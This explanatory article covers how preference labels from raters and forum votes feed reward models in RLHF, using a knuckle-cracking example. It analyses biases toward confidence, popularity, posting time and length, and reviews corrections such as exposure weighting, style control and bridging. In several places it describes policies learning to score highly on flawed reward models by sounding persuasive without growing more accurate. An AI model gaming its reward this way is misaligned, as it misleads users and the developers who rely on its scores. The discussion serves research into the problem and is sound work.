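# How preference labels that favour popular or confident answers affect reward models

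## What a preference label records and how a reward model learns from it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that had to continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then kept going with text about the governor of Florida and some calendar trivia. Developers therefore train the model further, and part of this training uses people's choices between answers. Someone reads two answers to the same question and picks one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second program to predict which answer people will pick, then adjust the language model until it writes answers that the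 second program scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A *preference label* records that a person, a group or a model chose one answer to a question over another. A *rater* is anyone, paid or not, whose choice becomes a preference label. The *reward model* is the program that learns from the labels to give an answer a single score, and the *policy* is the language model that developers train to produce high-scoring answers.

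People choose answers for many reasons besides whether they are true. They may choose an answer because other people already liked it, because it sounds confident, or because it ends with a reference. This becomes a problem when a language model learns to produce the answers that people choose for these reasons.

This later training no longer relies on RLHF alone. Lambert also lists imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Many everyday questions have a true answer that no program can check, and training on those still relies heavily on raters' judgement.

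### One question and four answers

"Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" is a question of this kind. Suppose that four answers to it are in circulation:

- **The popular answer:** "Yes. Every crack wears away cartilage, and after enough years you will have arthritis." It is false, it sounds certain, and hundreds of forum readers have upvoted it.
- **The hedged answer:** "Probably not, I think. The studies found no link, but they were small." It is true. A *hedge* is a phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I think".
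- **The well-sourced answer:** "No. deWeber and colleagues found knuckle cracking no more common in people with hand arthritis than in people without it." It is true, and the paper backs it.
- **The mis-sourced answer:** "Yes, it causes arthritis (Unsworth and others, 1971)." It is false. The paper exists, but its subject is the bubbles that make the cracking sound.

The false answers are plausible. In *Knuckle Cracking and Hand Osteoarthritis*, deWeber, Olszewski and Ortolano (2011) call the link between the two an urban legend, but note that the force that cracks a knuckle exceeds the level that can damage cartilage in laboratory tests, and that collapsing bubbles are known to wear down ship propellers. They questioned 215 people aged 50 to 89 who had had a hand X-ray. Of these, 18.0% of those with osteoarthritis cracked their knuckles, compared with 23.2% of those without, a gap that chance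 could easily produce. Only 43 of the 215 cracked their knuckles, and the study relied on people's memory of their habits. *Does knuckle popping lead to arthritis?* (2016), an evidence summary for family doctors, also answers no, and grades the evidence B on a scale where A is best. So "no" is the right answer, and a small hedge is justified.

### From two answers to a label

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic procedure, in which a person sees two responses and is typically asked to choose the more helpful and honest one. Some developers use an eight-step scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that they still reduce the result to a win or loss before training. Askell and colleagues also turned the popularity of answers on Stack Exchange, a family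 of question-and-answer forums, into ranked pairs. A label that comes from counts of upvotes or likes is a *vote label*. Developers also often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that picks between answers in place of a person.

Whatever their origin, the training data contain a question, a chosen answer and a rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) object to single preference scores because such scores hide how raters decided and which trade-offs they made. They add that raters look for shortcuts, and it is easier to notice fluent writing than to check for a wrong fact.

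A rheumatologist and a hurried crowd worker might both prefer a well-sourced answer to a popular one, the rheumatologist because she knows the literature and the worker because a reference looks scholarly. Their labels for this comparison are identical, so the label alone doesn't show which reason produced it. If a mis-sourced answer replaced the well-sourced one, the worker would still pick the answer with the reference, but the rheumatologist would see two false answers and have to choose on some other ground.

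A preference label also shows only that an answer was preferred to the alternative shown. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, since every candidate may be wrong. If the mis-sourced answer beats the popular one, both the chosen and rejected answers are false.

Asking raters for honesty, as Askell and colleagues did, helps less than one might hope. Their definition of honesty includes *calibration*, meaning that an assistant that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Raters can't judge this from a single pair of answers, because they would need many answers with known outcomes to tell whether "probably not" expressed the right amount of doubt.

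### From labels to a score

The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into one number, *r*. To fit that number to the labels, developers borrow a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change the probabilities.

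Training then looks for scores under which the observed choices were likely. For each label the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which Askell and colleagues write in the equivalent form log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). If the chosen answer already leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and the training step pushes the two scores much harder in the direction of the rater's choice.

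Neither formula contains a term for truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the reward model approximates human preferences, while the true reward stays unobserved. If ten raters compare the popular answer with the hedged one and seven choose the popular answer, the scores that fit best put it ahead by log(7/3), about 0.85 points. If seven of a different ten raters know the medical literature, the popular answer may well trail by 0.85 instead, even though the facts about knuckles are the same. According to the survey, pooling many people's comparisons yields one score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the labels, rather than a neutral "human preference".

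A reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it must learn which features of the text went along with winning. In an invented example, raters pick a confident answer over a hedged one 70% of the time when the two are equally accurate, and a true answer over a false one 60% of the time when the two sound equally confident. If the effects add up, confidence is worth 0.85 points and truth 0.41. Because the raters favour confidence more strongly than truth, a confident false answer outscores a hedged true one by 0.44 points, and the model predicts that the false answer will win 61% of comparisons between them.

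### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. This repeats over many rounds, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. Best-of-n selection is simpler. The policy generates n answers to the same question, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy does not change unless developers then train it on the highest-scoring answers, a variant that Lambert describes as rejection sampling.

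Both procedures use only the total score. With the invented numbers above, and no credit for references, the well-sourced answer would score 1.26 because it is both confident and true. Best-of-4 selection over the four knuckle answers would therefore return a good answer even though the score is flawed. If the well-sourced answer were not in the pool, a false answer would win. The harm done by rewarding confidence therefore depends partly on whether the policy can produce answers that are both confident and right.

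Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the labels, a method known as direct preference optimization. The problem remains, because the policy learns from the same choices and the labels still don't record the reasons for them.

### Popular, preferred, persuasive, true and sourced

Five descriptions of a good answer are easily confused. An answer is *popular* if many people have upvoted or liked it, which depends partly on how many people saw it. It is *preferred* if a rater chose it over a particular alternative, *persuasive* if readers come to believe its claim, *true* if the claim is correct, and *sourced* if it cites a page that supports the claim.

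| Answer | Popular | Persuasive | True | Sourced | Who would prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Yes | Yes, to many readers | No | No | Someone who has heard the warning since childhood |
| Hedged | No | Weakly | Yes | No | A rheumatologist, over either false answer |
| Well-sourced | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | A rheumatologist, or anyone who opens the references |
| Mis-sourced | No | Yes, until someone opens the paper | No | No | A hurried rater who only looks for a reference |

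For any two of these properties, an answer can have one and lack the other. A forum reader may upvote the popular answer without scrolling down to the well-sourced one, so the popular answer might not win a direct comparison. A rater may prefer the hedged answer for its modesty without being persuaded by it, and still believe that knuckle cracking is bad for the joints. The hedged answer is true but cites no sources. An answer could also be sourced but false, if it accurately cited a website that repeats the legend.

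The hurried rater comparing the well-sourced answer with the mis-sourced one has no reason to prefer either, because both cite a reference and sound confident. The label would be close to random, even though an accurate label would be most useful for this pair.

### The argument and what would refute it

The worry about preference labels comes down to an argument with three premises:

1. Preference labels reward popularity and confidence apart from truth.
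2. Reward models learn this from the labels, and may enlarge it.
3. Training a policy on the reward moves its answers in the same direction.

Therefore, answers grow more persuasive without being better supported.

Premise 1 depends on the words "apart from truth". If confident answers are usually correct, a rater who goes by tone is using a sensible cue. Researchers can test the premise by holding an answer's content fixed and changing only its wording or the number of votes displayed. If raters' choices do not change, the premise is wrong. Votes allow a further test. If they reflect only quality, equally good answers should collect equal support whether they appeared early or late, and whether a hundred people saw them or ten thousand.

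Premise 2 would be false if a reward model trained on labels that favour confident answers gave the same score to a confident and a hedged version of the same claim. Testing the part about enlargement requires measuring the gap between the two scores. If raters choose the confident version 60% of the time, a model that copies their preference should score that version about 0.41 points higher. Only a wider gap would show that the model had enlarged the preference.

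Finding that a policy's answers are no more confident after training on the reward than before would refute premise 3. The comparison needs the earlier answers because a policy that already sounded certain before this training did not learn to do so from the reward.

The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true. Labels also reward truth to some degree, so training might make answers both more confident and more accurate, and readers would then be right to find them more convincing. Testing this requires measuring, for the same answers, how many readers come to believe the claims and how many of the claims hold up when checked. If accuracy rises as fast as belief, the conclusion is false.

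## What votes measure when they are used as preference labels

Paid raters are slow and expensive, whereas forum users have left millions of votes on answers that anyone can download. Askell and colleagues used votes because they worried that small sets of paid comparisons would hold reward models back. They added a training stage between learning to predict text and learning from raters, using public data from Stack Exchange and Reddit, along with Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reversed as vandalism. Large models that went through this stage did better after 500 or 5,000 further comparisons than models that skipped it.

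An upvote carries less information than a paid rater's choice. The rater has seen both answers and has instructions about what to look for. A forum user may have read only the top answer, and may upvote it because it fixed a problem, was funny, or agreed with what the user already thought. The developer later pairs two answers and labels the one with more votes as preferred, although no forum user was asked to choose between them.

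### From counts to pairs

Askell and colleagues gave each Stack Exchange answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

The answer with the higher score is labelled as chosen. The score uses the logarithm of the upvote count, so going from 3 upvotes to 7 adds one point, as does going from 1,023 to 2,047. Acceptance by the asker also adds one point, about as much as doubling the votes. Reddit has no accepted answers, so its comments were paired by votes alone.

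Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, also used the size of the lead. They filtered Stack Exchange down to 905,000 posts, in each of which at least one answer had 30% more upvotes than another. Their loss for a pair is

max(0, λ − [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]), where λ = log₁₀(upvotes of chosen / upvotes of rejected)

Training pushes the two answers' scores apart until the chosen answer leads by λ, a margin that depends on the ratio of their votes. An answer with ten times the votes of its rival has to lead by 1 point, and one with twice the votes by 0.3 points. Training therefore uses the vote ratio as a measure of how much better the chosen answer is.

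The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built from Reddit, holds 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, engineering and legal advice. It includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted after the other one. When the earlier comment has the higher score, it may have been helped by being visible for longer, so the scores are weak evidence of which comment readers preferred.

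The three methods can label the same forum page differently. Suppose someone posts the popular answer about knuckle cracking within minutes of the question, and it collects 300 upvotes. The well-sourced answer arrives the next day and collects 100. Askell and colleagues' formula scores the popular answer 8 and the well-sourced one 7, so the popular answer ranks higher unless the asker accepts the well-sourced one, which would tie them at 8. Rosset and colleagues' method ignores acceptance and labels the popular answer as better either way, with a required margin of 0.48. SHP would produce no label, because the answer with more upvotes was posted first.

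Leaving the pair out avoids a false label without supplying a correct one. The rule also means that the chosen comment in every SHP pair is the later one, so a reward model could learn to favour any wording that marks a comment as late, such as a remark about what everyone else in the thread has missed.

### Exposure and posting time

A simple way to think about an upvote count is as a product:

expected upvotes = number of people who see the answer × share of them who upvote it

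Only the second factor relates to the answer's quality. In the knuckle example, 10,000 people might have seen the popular answer and 3% of them upvoted it, while 500 saw the well-sourced answer and 20% upvoted it. The well-sourced answer's upvote rate would be almost seven times higher, but it would still have 200 fewer votes. If a forum logs how many people saw each answer, developers can try to correct for exposure by dividing votes by views, but the datasets above don't include view counts.

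Votes are strongly associated with posting time. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question on the mathematics site of Stack Exchange. The earlier answer had the higher score in 67.3% of pairs, while the longer answer had the higher score in only 52.9%. Among pairs whose scores differed by at least five, the earlier answer had the higher score 76.4% of the time. A developer who keeps only pairs with large score differences, hoping for cleaner labels, therefore gets labels that follow posting time more closely.

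Early answers may deserve some of their extra votes. People who know a subject well may answer faster, and a good early answer may discourage other experts from writing one. Because posting times weren't random, we can't tell how much of the 67.3% reflects quality and how much reflects the advantage of posting early. A reward model trained on these pairs can't tell either.

Votes are also hard to compare across questions, because some questions attract more votes for whatever anyone writes under them. Spangher and colleagues ran into this problem with 100,000 mathematics answers, half of them successful (accepted by the asker, with a score of at least 3) and half unsuccessful (a score of 0 or less). They measured how well simple models based on word frequencies could tell the two groups apart, using the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random successful answer above a random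 unsuccessful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A model given only the answers reached 0.658, and one given only the questions reached 0.650.

After Spangher and colleagues balanced the data by type of question and by year, the question-only model fell to 0.469, while the answer-only model still reached 0.621. So votes carry information about the answer as well as the question. Developers who compare only answers to the same question, as Rosset and colleagues and the SHP team did, avoid the effect of differences between questions, but posting order can still affect the votes.

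The balancing did not remove every effect of attention. Answers containing words such as "edit" and "added" were still more likely to be in the successful group. Authors often add these words when they return to an answer that people are already reading and commenting on. The revision may well improve the answer, but a reward model could also learn to favour the word "edit" itself.

Votes also don't expire. A reader who upvoted the popular knuckle answer in 2009 could not have known about the X-ray study that deWeber and colleagues published in 2011. That upvote still counts unless the reader withdraws it, and few readers return to a settled question. An answer about software can be correct when people vote for it, then be wrong two versions later and still have the same score.

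### Votes that follow earlier votes

Readers can usually see earlier votes when they cast their own. Reddit shows the score beside the comment, and Stack Exchange typically lists answers in order of votes, with the accepted one marked. An early lead therefore brings an answer more readers and also shows them that others approved of it. The extra exposure would do limited damage if readers judged independently, because a large number of votes would at least give a reliable share of upvotes.

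Researchers call the second effect herding. The Stanford team cites a randomised experiment by Muchnik and colleagues (2013) as evidence that a high score makes further positive votes more likely. Randomisation matters because in ordinary forum data, a comment could have both a high score and later upvotes simply because it is good. Spangher and colleagues cite a similar result from Salganik and colleagues (2006), who studied cultural markets and found that people judged the same works differently depending on what they could see of others' choices.

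When voters follow earlier votes, two equally good answers can end up with very different vote counts. In an invented extreme case, two such answers start with one vote each, and every new voter upvotes one of them with a probability equal to its current share of the votes. An answer with 60% of the votes therefore gets the next one 60% of the time. Statisticians call this process a Pólya urn. As votes accumulate, each answer's share settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. In two cases out of three, one answer ends up with at least twice as many votes as the other, and in one case out of five, it ends up with at least nine times as many.

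Real voters pay some attention to the text, and downvotes can lower an undeserving answer's score, so actual forums should be less extreme than this. The example still matters for the common advice to train only on pairs with a large score ratio. The SHP documentation suggests that developers consider a cutoff such as two to one, because those preferences give a stronger signal. In a test on the cooking forum, a model trained on such pairs predicted new labels better for most of the range, but those labels also came from votes. If herding produces many of the large ratios, a model can get better at predicting which comment scored higher without getting better at recognising the better comment. In Rosset and colleagues' method the ratio also sets the margin, so an answer that got ahead by luck is treated as much better.

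The timing rule in SHP doesn't remove herding. A late comment that overtakes an early one has overcome a disadvantage, but once it is ahead, its score begins to attract votes. The SHP team warns that its labels may differ from those independent votes would have given, and adds that nobody knows whether herding changes users' opinions of a comment temporarily or permanently.

### The asker's choice

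On Stack Exchange, the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. This looks like better evidence than an upvote because the asker has the problem and can often try the solution, such as a repair to a broken script. But if the question is about arthritis, the asker can't quickly find out whether the answer is right and has to go by how convincing it is.

Spangher and colleagues treat acceptance as a separate kind of preference. Their dataset covers 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including mathematics, programming and fiction. They sort preferences into decisions by one responsible person or body, selections by experts, and votes by a community. Stack Overflow, the programming site of Stack Exchange, has all three for the same kind of text. Acceptance is a decision by one person, a bounty (reputation points that the asker or another user offers for a good answer) counts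 as a selection by experts, and votes come from the community.

Votes and acceptance are not fully independent. The asker can see the votes before accepting an answer, and later voters can see which answer the asker accepted. An asker may also accept the first answer that works and never return to read a better one, and many askers never accept any answer. The point that Askell and colleagues added for accepted answers, which was meant to supplement the votes, therefore partly repeats them.

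Spangher and colleagues had language models write programs to check mathematics answers for features such as correct formulas and machine-verifiable proofs. These correctness checks barely predicted which answers askers accepted, with an AUC of 0.55 or less. Criteria written in plain words, which a language model applied by reading the answer, reached 0.65 to 0.66. The strongest criteria were that an answer should justify every inference, argue briefly and clearly, and state all its assumptions.

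Acceptance seems to be weak evidence of whatever these programs could verify, so a reward model trained on it will probably learn mostly other things. Askers may still care whether the mathematics is right. If nearly every answer to a question is correct, correctness can't explain which one the asker picked. The automatic checks may also be poor at judging informal proofs, and a requirement that every inference be justified is itself partly about correctness.

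Some of those other things are hard to put into words. Spangher and colleagues compared a model that received only scores on written criteria with one trained on the full texts and the recorded choices. The second model predicted people's preferences better in nearly every task. As a share of what could be predicted, the gap was largest for community votes, and it tended to grow with the number of people judging. Two annotators read texts that contributed to the gap and often found clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea in them.

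Part of this gap may come from herding or some other accident that the full model has learned to recognise from the text. The gap remained after Spangher and colleagues removed the accidents they found, though they can't rule out others. Still, when the two models disagreed about which mathematics answer an asker had accepted, the full model was right 1.4 times as often as the one with written criteria. This modest advantage is a reason to think that replacing human choices with a checklist would lose something people value.

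### Training a reward model on votes alone

Rosset and colleagues wanted a reward model that could score forum answers and machine-written answers on the same scale. ChatGPT wrote the machine answers. The researchers suspected that votes alone wouldn't be enough, since users upvote for many reasons and popular answers tend to become more popular. So they added pairs of answers in which one should be better for a known reason.

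| Kind of pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The answer with more upvotes | An answer with fewer upvotes to the same question |
| Relevance | An answer to the question | An answer to a related question |
| Groundedness | A machine answer written with relevant search results | A machine answer written without them |
| Truthfulness | An answer with its facts intact | A machine answer with false but believable claims put into it |
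| Relevant grounding | A machine answer written from relevant passages | A machine answer written from irrelevant passages |
| Thoroughness | A machine-made combination of the two top-voted answers | An answer with fewer upvotes than either |

To create the truthfulness pairs, Rosset and colleagues had ChatGPT split a good answer into separate claims, make them false one at a time and join them into fluent text again. They found this was the best way to get answers that were certainly wrong, because language models otherwise tended not to write false information when asked.

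They then trained small reward models, with about 220 million parameters, on different mixtures of these pairs. The main test used 500 difficult research questions, such as what factors determine foreign exchange rates. GPT-4, ChatGPT and a smaller model called Vicuna answered them, some using web searches. At least three people judged each pair of answers, and the test measured how often a reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the majority preferred, which would be 50% of the time by guessing.

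| Training pairs | Agreement with human judges |
|---|---|
| Votes only | 38.3% |
| Votes and relevance | 34.2% |
| The above and groundedness | 56.5% |
| The above, truthfulness and relevant grounding | 65.9% |
| All six kinds | 66.8% |

GPT-4, which was given all the answers at once, agreed with the judges in 65.4% of cases and rated another 8.9% as ties.

The votes-only model scored 38.3%. A model that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%, so it must have learned something that made its choices worse than chance. In pairs comparing GPT-4 with ChatGPT, the judges preferred GPT-4 94% of the time, but the votes-only model agreed with the majority only 28% of the time. It tended to put first the answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The model trained on all six kinds of pair tended to put GPT-4's answers first and text-davinci-003's last.

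This result is an unreliable measure of how misleading votes are, because the votes-only model was trained only on human writing and every answer in the test came from a machine. Forum users write differently from ChatGPT, and a reward model that has learned to recognise a good forum answer may score an unfamiliar style unpredictably. Rosset and colleagues name style as one cause of the failure, along with noise in the votes and a lack of irrelevant answers in the training data.

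The order in which the scores improved supports this explanation. Relevance pairs, which also came from forum users' answers, didn't help. The first large gain came with groundedness pairs, the first to contain machine-written text. Rosset and colleagues also had people check each kind of pair, and said they dropped any kind where people chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time. People preferred ChatGPT with search results to ChatGPT without them in only 57.4% of pairs, so the rule excludes that comparison, which is the one in the table's groundedness row. In the remaining versions, a machine answer with search results beats an off-topic or badly rated human one. A reward model can learn from those pairs to favour ChatGPT's style without learning anything about evidence.

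Still, the groundedness pairs changed both style and content, so the gain can't be attributed to style alone. One way to separate the two would be to have ChatGPT rewrite forum answers in its own style, keep the original votes as labels, and train a reward model on them. Agreement well above 50% would mean that unfamiliar style had been the main problem, while continued low agreement would mean that the main problem was the votes.

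The distinction matters less to a developer than to someone who wants to understand votes. In RLHF the reward model always scores machine-written answers, so one that has learned only from votes on human writing is unsafe to use there, whichever explanation is right. Askell and colleagues partly avoided the problem by training their reward models on votes first and then on more specific comparisons.

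### The case for votes

Votes match people's preferences much better on the kind of text they come from. Rosset and colleagues showed people the top-voted and the worst-rated human answers to the same question, and people chose the top-voted one in 79.1% of 134 pairs. The votes were therefore far from arbitrary, but top against worst is the easiest comparison between forum answers, so the result doesn't show how well votes separate the best answer from the second best.

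Voters also have an advantage over hired raters, because many came to the page with the same question and some have tried the answer. A user of an engineering forum may be an engineer, whereas a crowd worker may have to judge an answer about load-bearing walls with no relevant knowledge. Votes are available for obscure subjects, too. Rosset and colleagues drew on 159 Stack Exchange sites, and hiring competent raters for each would be very expensive.

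Paid comparisons also have faults. In the same set of checks, people compared the top-voted human answer with a ChatGPT answer to which false claims had been deliberately added. They chose the human answer in only 61.0% of pairs, even though their instructions listed truthfulness among the qualities to consider. GPT-4, used as a judge, chose the human answer 87.2% of the time. So agreement with human judges, on which the votes-only model did so badly, does not measure truth either.

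The SHP team says that the comment voters preferred is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments in its dataset cite no sources. The forum for history questions is an exception, because its moderators expect sources. They have already removed many unsupported answers before anyone votes, so voters there choose among better answers. The same number of upvotes can therefore mean quite different things across the 18 forums that SHP combines.

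Researchers still use these labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses SHP pairs as training data and scores the resulting answers with a reward model called SteamSHP. The SHP team trained SteamSHP on the same dataset and on comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. A policy that had learned what Reddit users upvote would therefore score well even if its answers were no more accurate than before.

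## Correcting votes for exposure, herding and shared error

SHP's posting-time rule discards doubtful pairs, and the pairs that Rosset and colleagues constructed add evidence from outside the votes. Developers can also try to correct the votes themselves. Each correction fixes one fault and depends on an assumption about the voters that the votes alone can't confirm.

### Dividing votes by exposure

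Suppose 1,000 people open a forum page. All see the first answer, and 30 upvote it. Only 200 scroll down to the second answer, and 16 upvote it. The first answer leads by 30 votes to 16, but only 3% of the people who saw it upvoted it, compared with 8% for the second.

*Inverse-exposure weighting*, a form of inverse-propensity weighting, divides each vote by the chance that a visitor to the page saw the answer. That chance is 1 for the first answer and 0.2 for the second. Each vote for the second answer therefore counts as five, and the second answer wins by 80 to 30.

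The 80 is an estimate of the votes the second answer would have received if everyone had seen it, and it is a good one only if the 800 people who stopped reading would have judged the answer as the 200 who read it did. People who keep scrolling may know more about the subject, or may have found the first answer unconvincing. If only 1% of the 800 would have upvoted the second answer, it would have received 24 votes with full exposure, and the first answer would still have led.

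Weighting also amplifies the effect of chance. If two people see an answer and one upvotes it, its approval rate is 50%. Developers can pull such rates towards the average until more votes come in, but this holds back the rarely seen answers that the weighting was meant to help.

The larger obstacle is that forums rarely record exposure. Stack Exchange shows how often people have opened a question's page, but not how many reached each answer. Finding out would require tracking how far each reader scrolls, and even then, an answer can be on the screen without anyone reading it. A forum could measure the effect of position by showing answers in random order to some readers, but it can't do that for votes already cast.

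Votes can be corrected in another way when a dataset shows who cast each one. On Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes by their own language-model writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The model could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later. The model's notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and X displayed them less often (13.1% against 18.0%).

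Li and Bakker then kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. Among these raters, the model's notes had a higher average score, 0.21 against 0.18, whereas the averages in the full data had been almost equal. This method avoids having to guess who saw which notes, but it used only 13,721 of the 108,169 ratings. It also relies on people who rate every note being similar to those who rate one. Li and Bakker checked this and found little difference in leniency or political leaning. Reading order could also affect the ratings, since someone who has learned the facts from one note may find the next one unnecessary. They could not correct for this because X's data don't include the order in which people read the notes.

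### Votes cast before anyone could follow them

Dividing by exposure doesn't correct for herding, which distorts the approval rate itself. One remedy is to use only votes that people cast before they could see what others thought. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) found in *The Myopia of Crowds* that Stack Exchange voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. Because the answer is the same in both periods, its quality can't easily explain the difference. A developer with dated votes could therefore drop those cast after acceptance, though the running score would still have influenced the rest.

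Twitter (now X) used a similar rule when it tested Community Notes under the name Birdwatch. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) judged raters' reliability using only ratings that were among a note's first five and came within 48 hours of its publication. These raters could see little of how others had voted, because a note needed five ratings to receive a public verdict and Twitter published the ratings data after a two-day delay.

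Early votes are more independent, but early voters may be unusual. Wojcik and colleagues say that people who follow a post's author are much more likely to rate notes on that author's posts. On a forum, the first readers of a question may be regulars, whose tastes differ from those of people who later arrive from a search engine.

### Separating style from the rest

Chatbot arenas are websites where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The operators turn these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. Visitors tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so some arenas add these features to the formula, a method called *style control*:

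P(a beats b) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + w × [style(a) − style(b)])

Here s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the two models, style(a) might be the length of answer a, and w is the weight of length in the votes. Headings, lists and bold type each get their own weight. The fit estimates strengths and weights together, and the ranking uses only the strengths.

In an invented example, model A beats model B in 65% of votes, a lead of 0.62 points. A's answers are typically twice as long as B's, and in the fit, doubling an answer's length adds 0.40 points. That leaves 0.22 points for everything else, so A would win about 55% of votes between answers of equal length. This calculation works only because length varies within each model's answers. If A's answers were always twice as long as its rivals', it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether voters preferred A for its length or for something else.

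Developers can do the same with a reward model by including a term for length during training and leaving it out when they score answers. This assumes that length has nothing to do with how good an answer is. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), which modelled Stack Exchange in an experiment with paid workers, defines an answer's quality as properties of its text that don't depend on where or how a site displays it. By that definition, an answer's place in a list is never part of its quality, so correcting for it removes nothing of value. Correcting for length might, because length is a property of the text.

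Naming the study makes the well-sourced knuckle answer longer, but another answer might reach the same length by repeating the question. Style control deducts the same amount from both, because w is an average over all the votes. The votes look the same whether long answers win because they contain more useful detail or because they look thorough, so they don't show whether the correction takes away credit the answers deserve.

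The notes that Li and Bakker studied have the same ambiguity. Their model's notes averaged 35.8 words and 1.51 links, against 26.9 words and 1.23 links for human notes, and raters praised the model's sources more often. Correcting for word and link counts would reduce the model's lead even if the extra links made its notes better. To settle this, someone would have to pad an answer without changing its content and see whether people then preferred it. Even a justified correction can shift a reward model's preference from length to some other surface feature.

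### When most people are wrong

All of these corrections are meant to recover what readers would have chosen under fair conditions. For the knuckle question, readers might still have chosen the popular answer.

Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for trusting a majority. If each person is right more often than not, and they judge independently, the majority is more reliable than any one of them and improves as the group grows. But if a common misconception makes each person wrong more often than not, the same arithmetic makes the majority less reliable than one person. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of being right. A majority of three is right if all three are (0.4³ = 0.064) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288), so its chance of being right is about 35%.

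| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A developer who pays for eleven raters per question instead of three therefore gets labels that look more reliable but are wrong more often on these questions. Real raters are also not fully independent. If all eleven had based their answers on the same magazine article, their votes would carry no more information than one rater's, and the majority would be right 40% of the time.

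Language models that make different errors can help correct one another. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had models attempt mathematics problems several times, then trained them further on the solutions that matched either the consensus of other models, the model's own most frequent answer, or the known correct answer. On the MATH-500 benchmark, training on the consensus of other models raised scores by 8.5 points, about 81% of the gain from training on correct answers. On every benchmark, it did at least as well as training on the model's own most frequent answer, which tends to repeat the model's mistakes. However, different models may have learned the same false claim from the same websites, and their agreement would not help correct it.

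Prelec and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to find the right answer when the majority is wrong. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The *surprisingly popular* rule then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, but "no" is more common than people expect.

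The knuckle question could work the same way. Of 100 people, 60 say that cracking causes arthritis and 40 say that it doesn't. The 60 think the danger is common knowledge and predict that 80% will say yes. The 40 know that the legend is widespread and predict 70%. The average prediction is 76% for yes and 24% for no. The actual share for no is 40%, which is higher than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it.

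The rule succeeds if people on average underestimate how many others know the truth. This is likely when the informed minority has heard of the common mistake and the majority has not heard of the correction. The rule fails when a minority holds a false belief and people on average underestimate how common it is. Suppose 15% of people believe that the moon landings were faked. They predict that 20% will say so, and everyone else predicts 8%. The average prediction is about 10%, which is below the actual 15%, so "faked" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it.

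Existing votes don't include the predictions the rule needs. Paid raters could supply them by answering one extra question per comparison ("What share of other raters will choose this answer?"). Ranking several answers is harder, because the original rule would require a prediction for every possible order, and four answers have 24 possible orders.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

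Political questions have a different problem, because one side may upvote a note for its conclusion and the other may reject it for the same reason. A simple count then favours whichever side has more voters. Community Notes uses a method called *bridging*, which looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. Wojcik and colleagues describe the original model:

rating = mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

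The rater term measures how generous someone's ratings are in general. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers inferred from past ratings alone, though on X they line up closely with the political left and right. Multiplying the rater's viewpoint by the note's raises the predicted rating if the signs match and lowers it if they differ. The note term is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score. In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 for X to display it.

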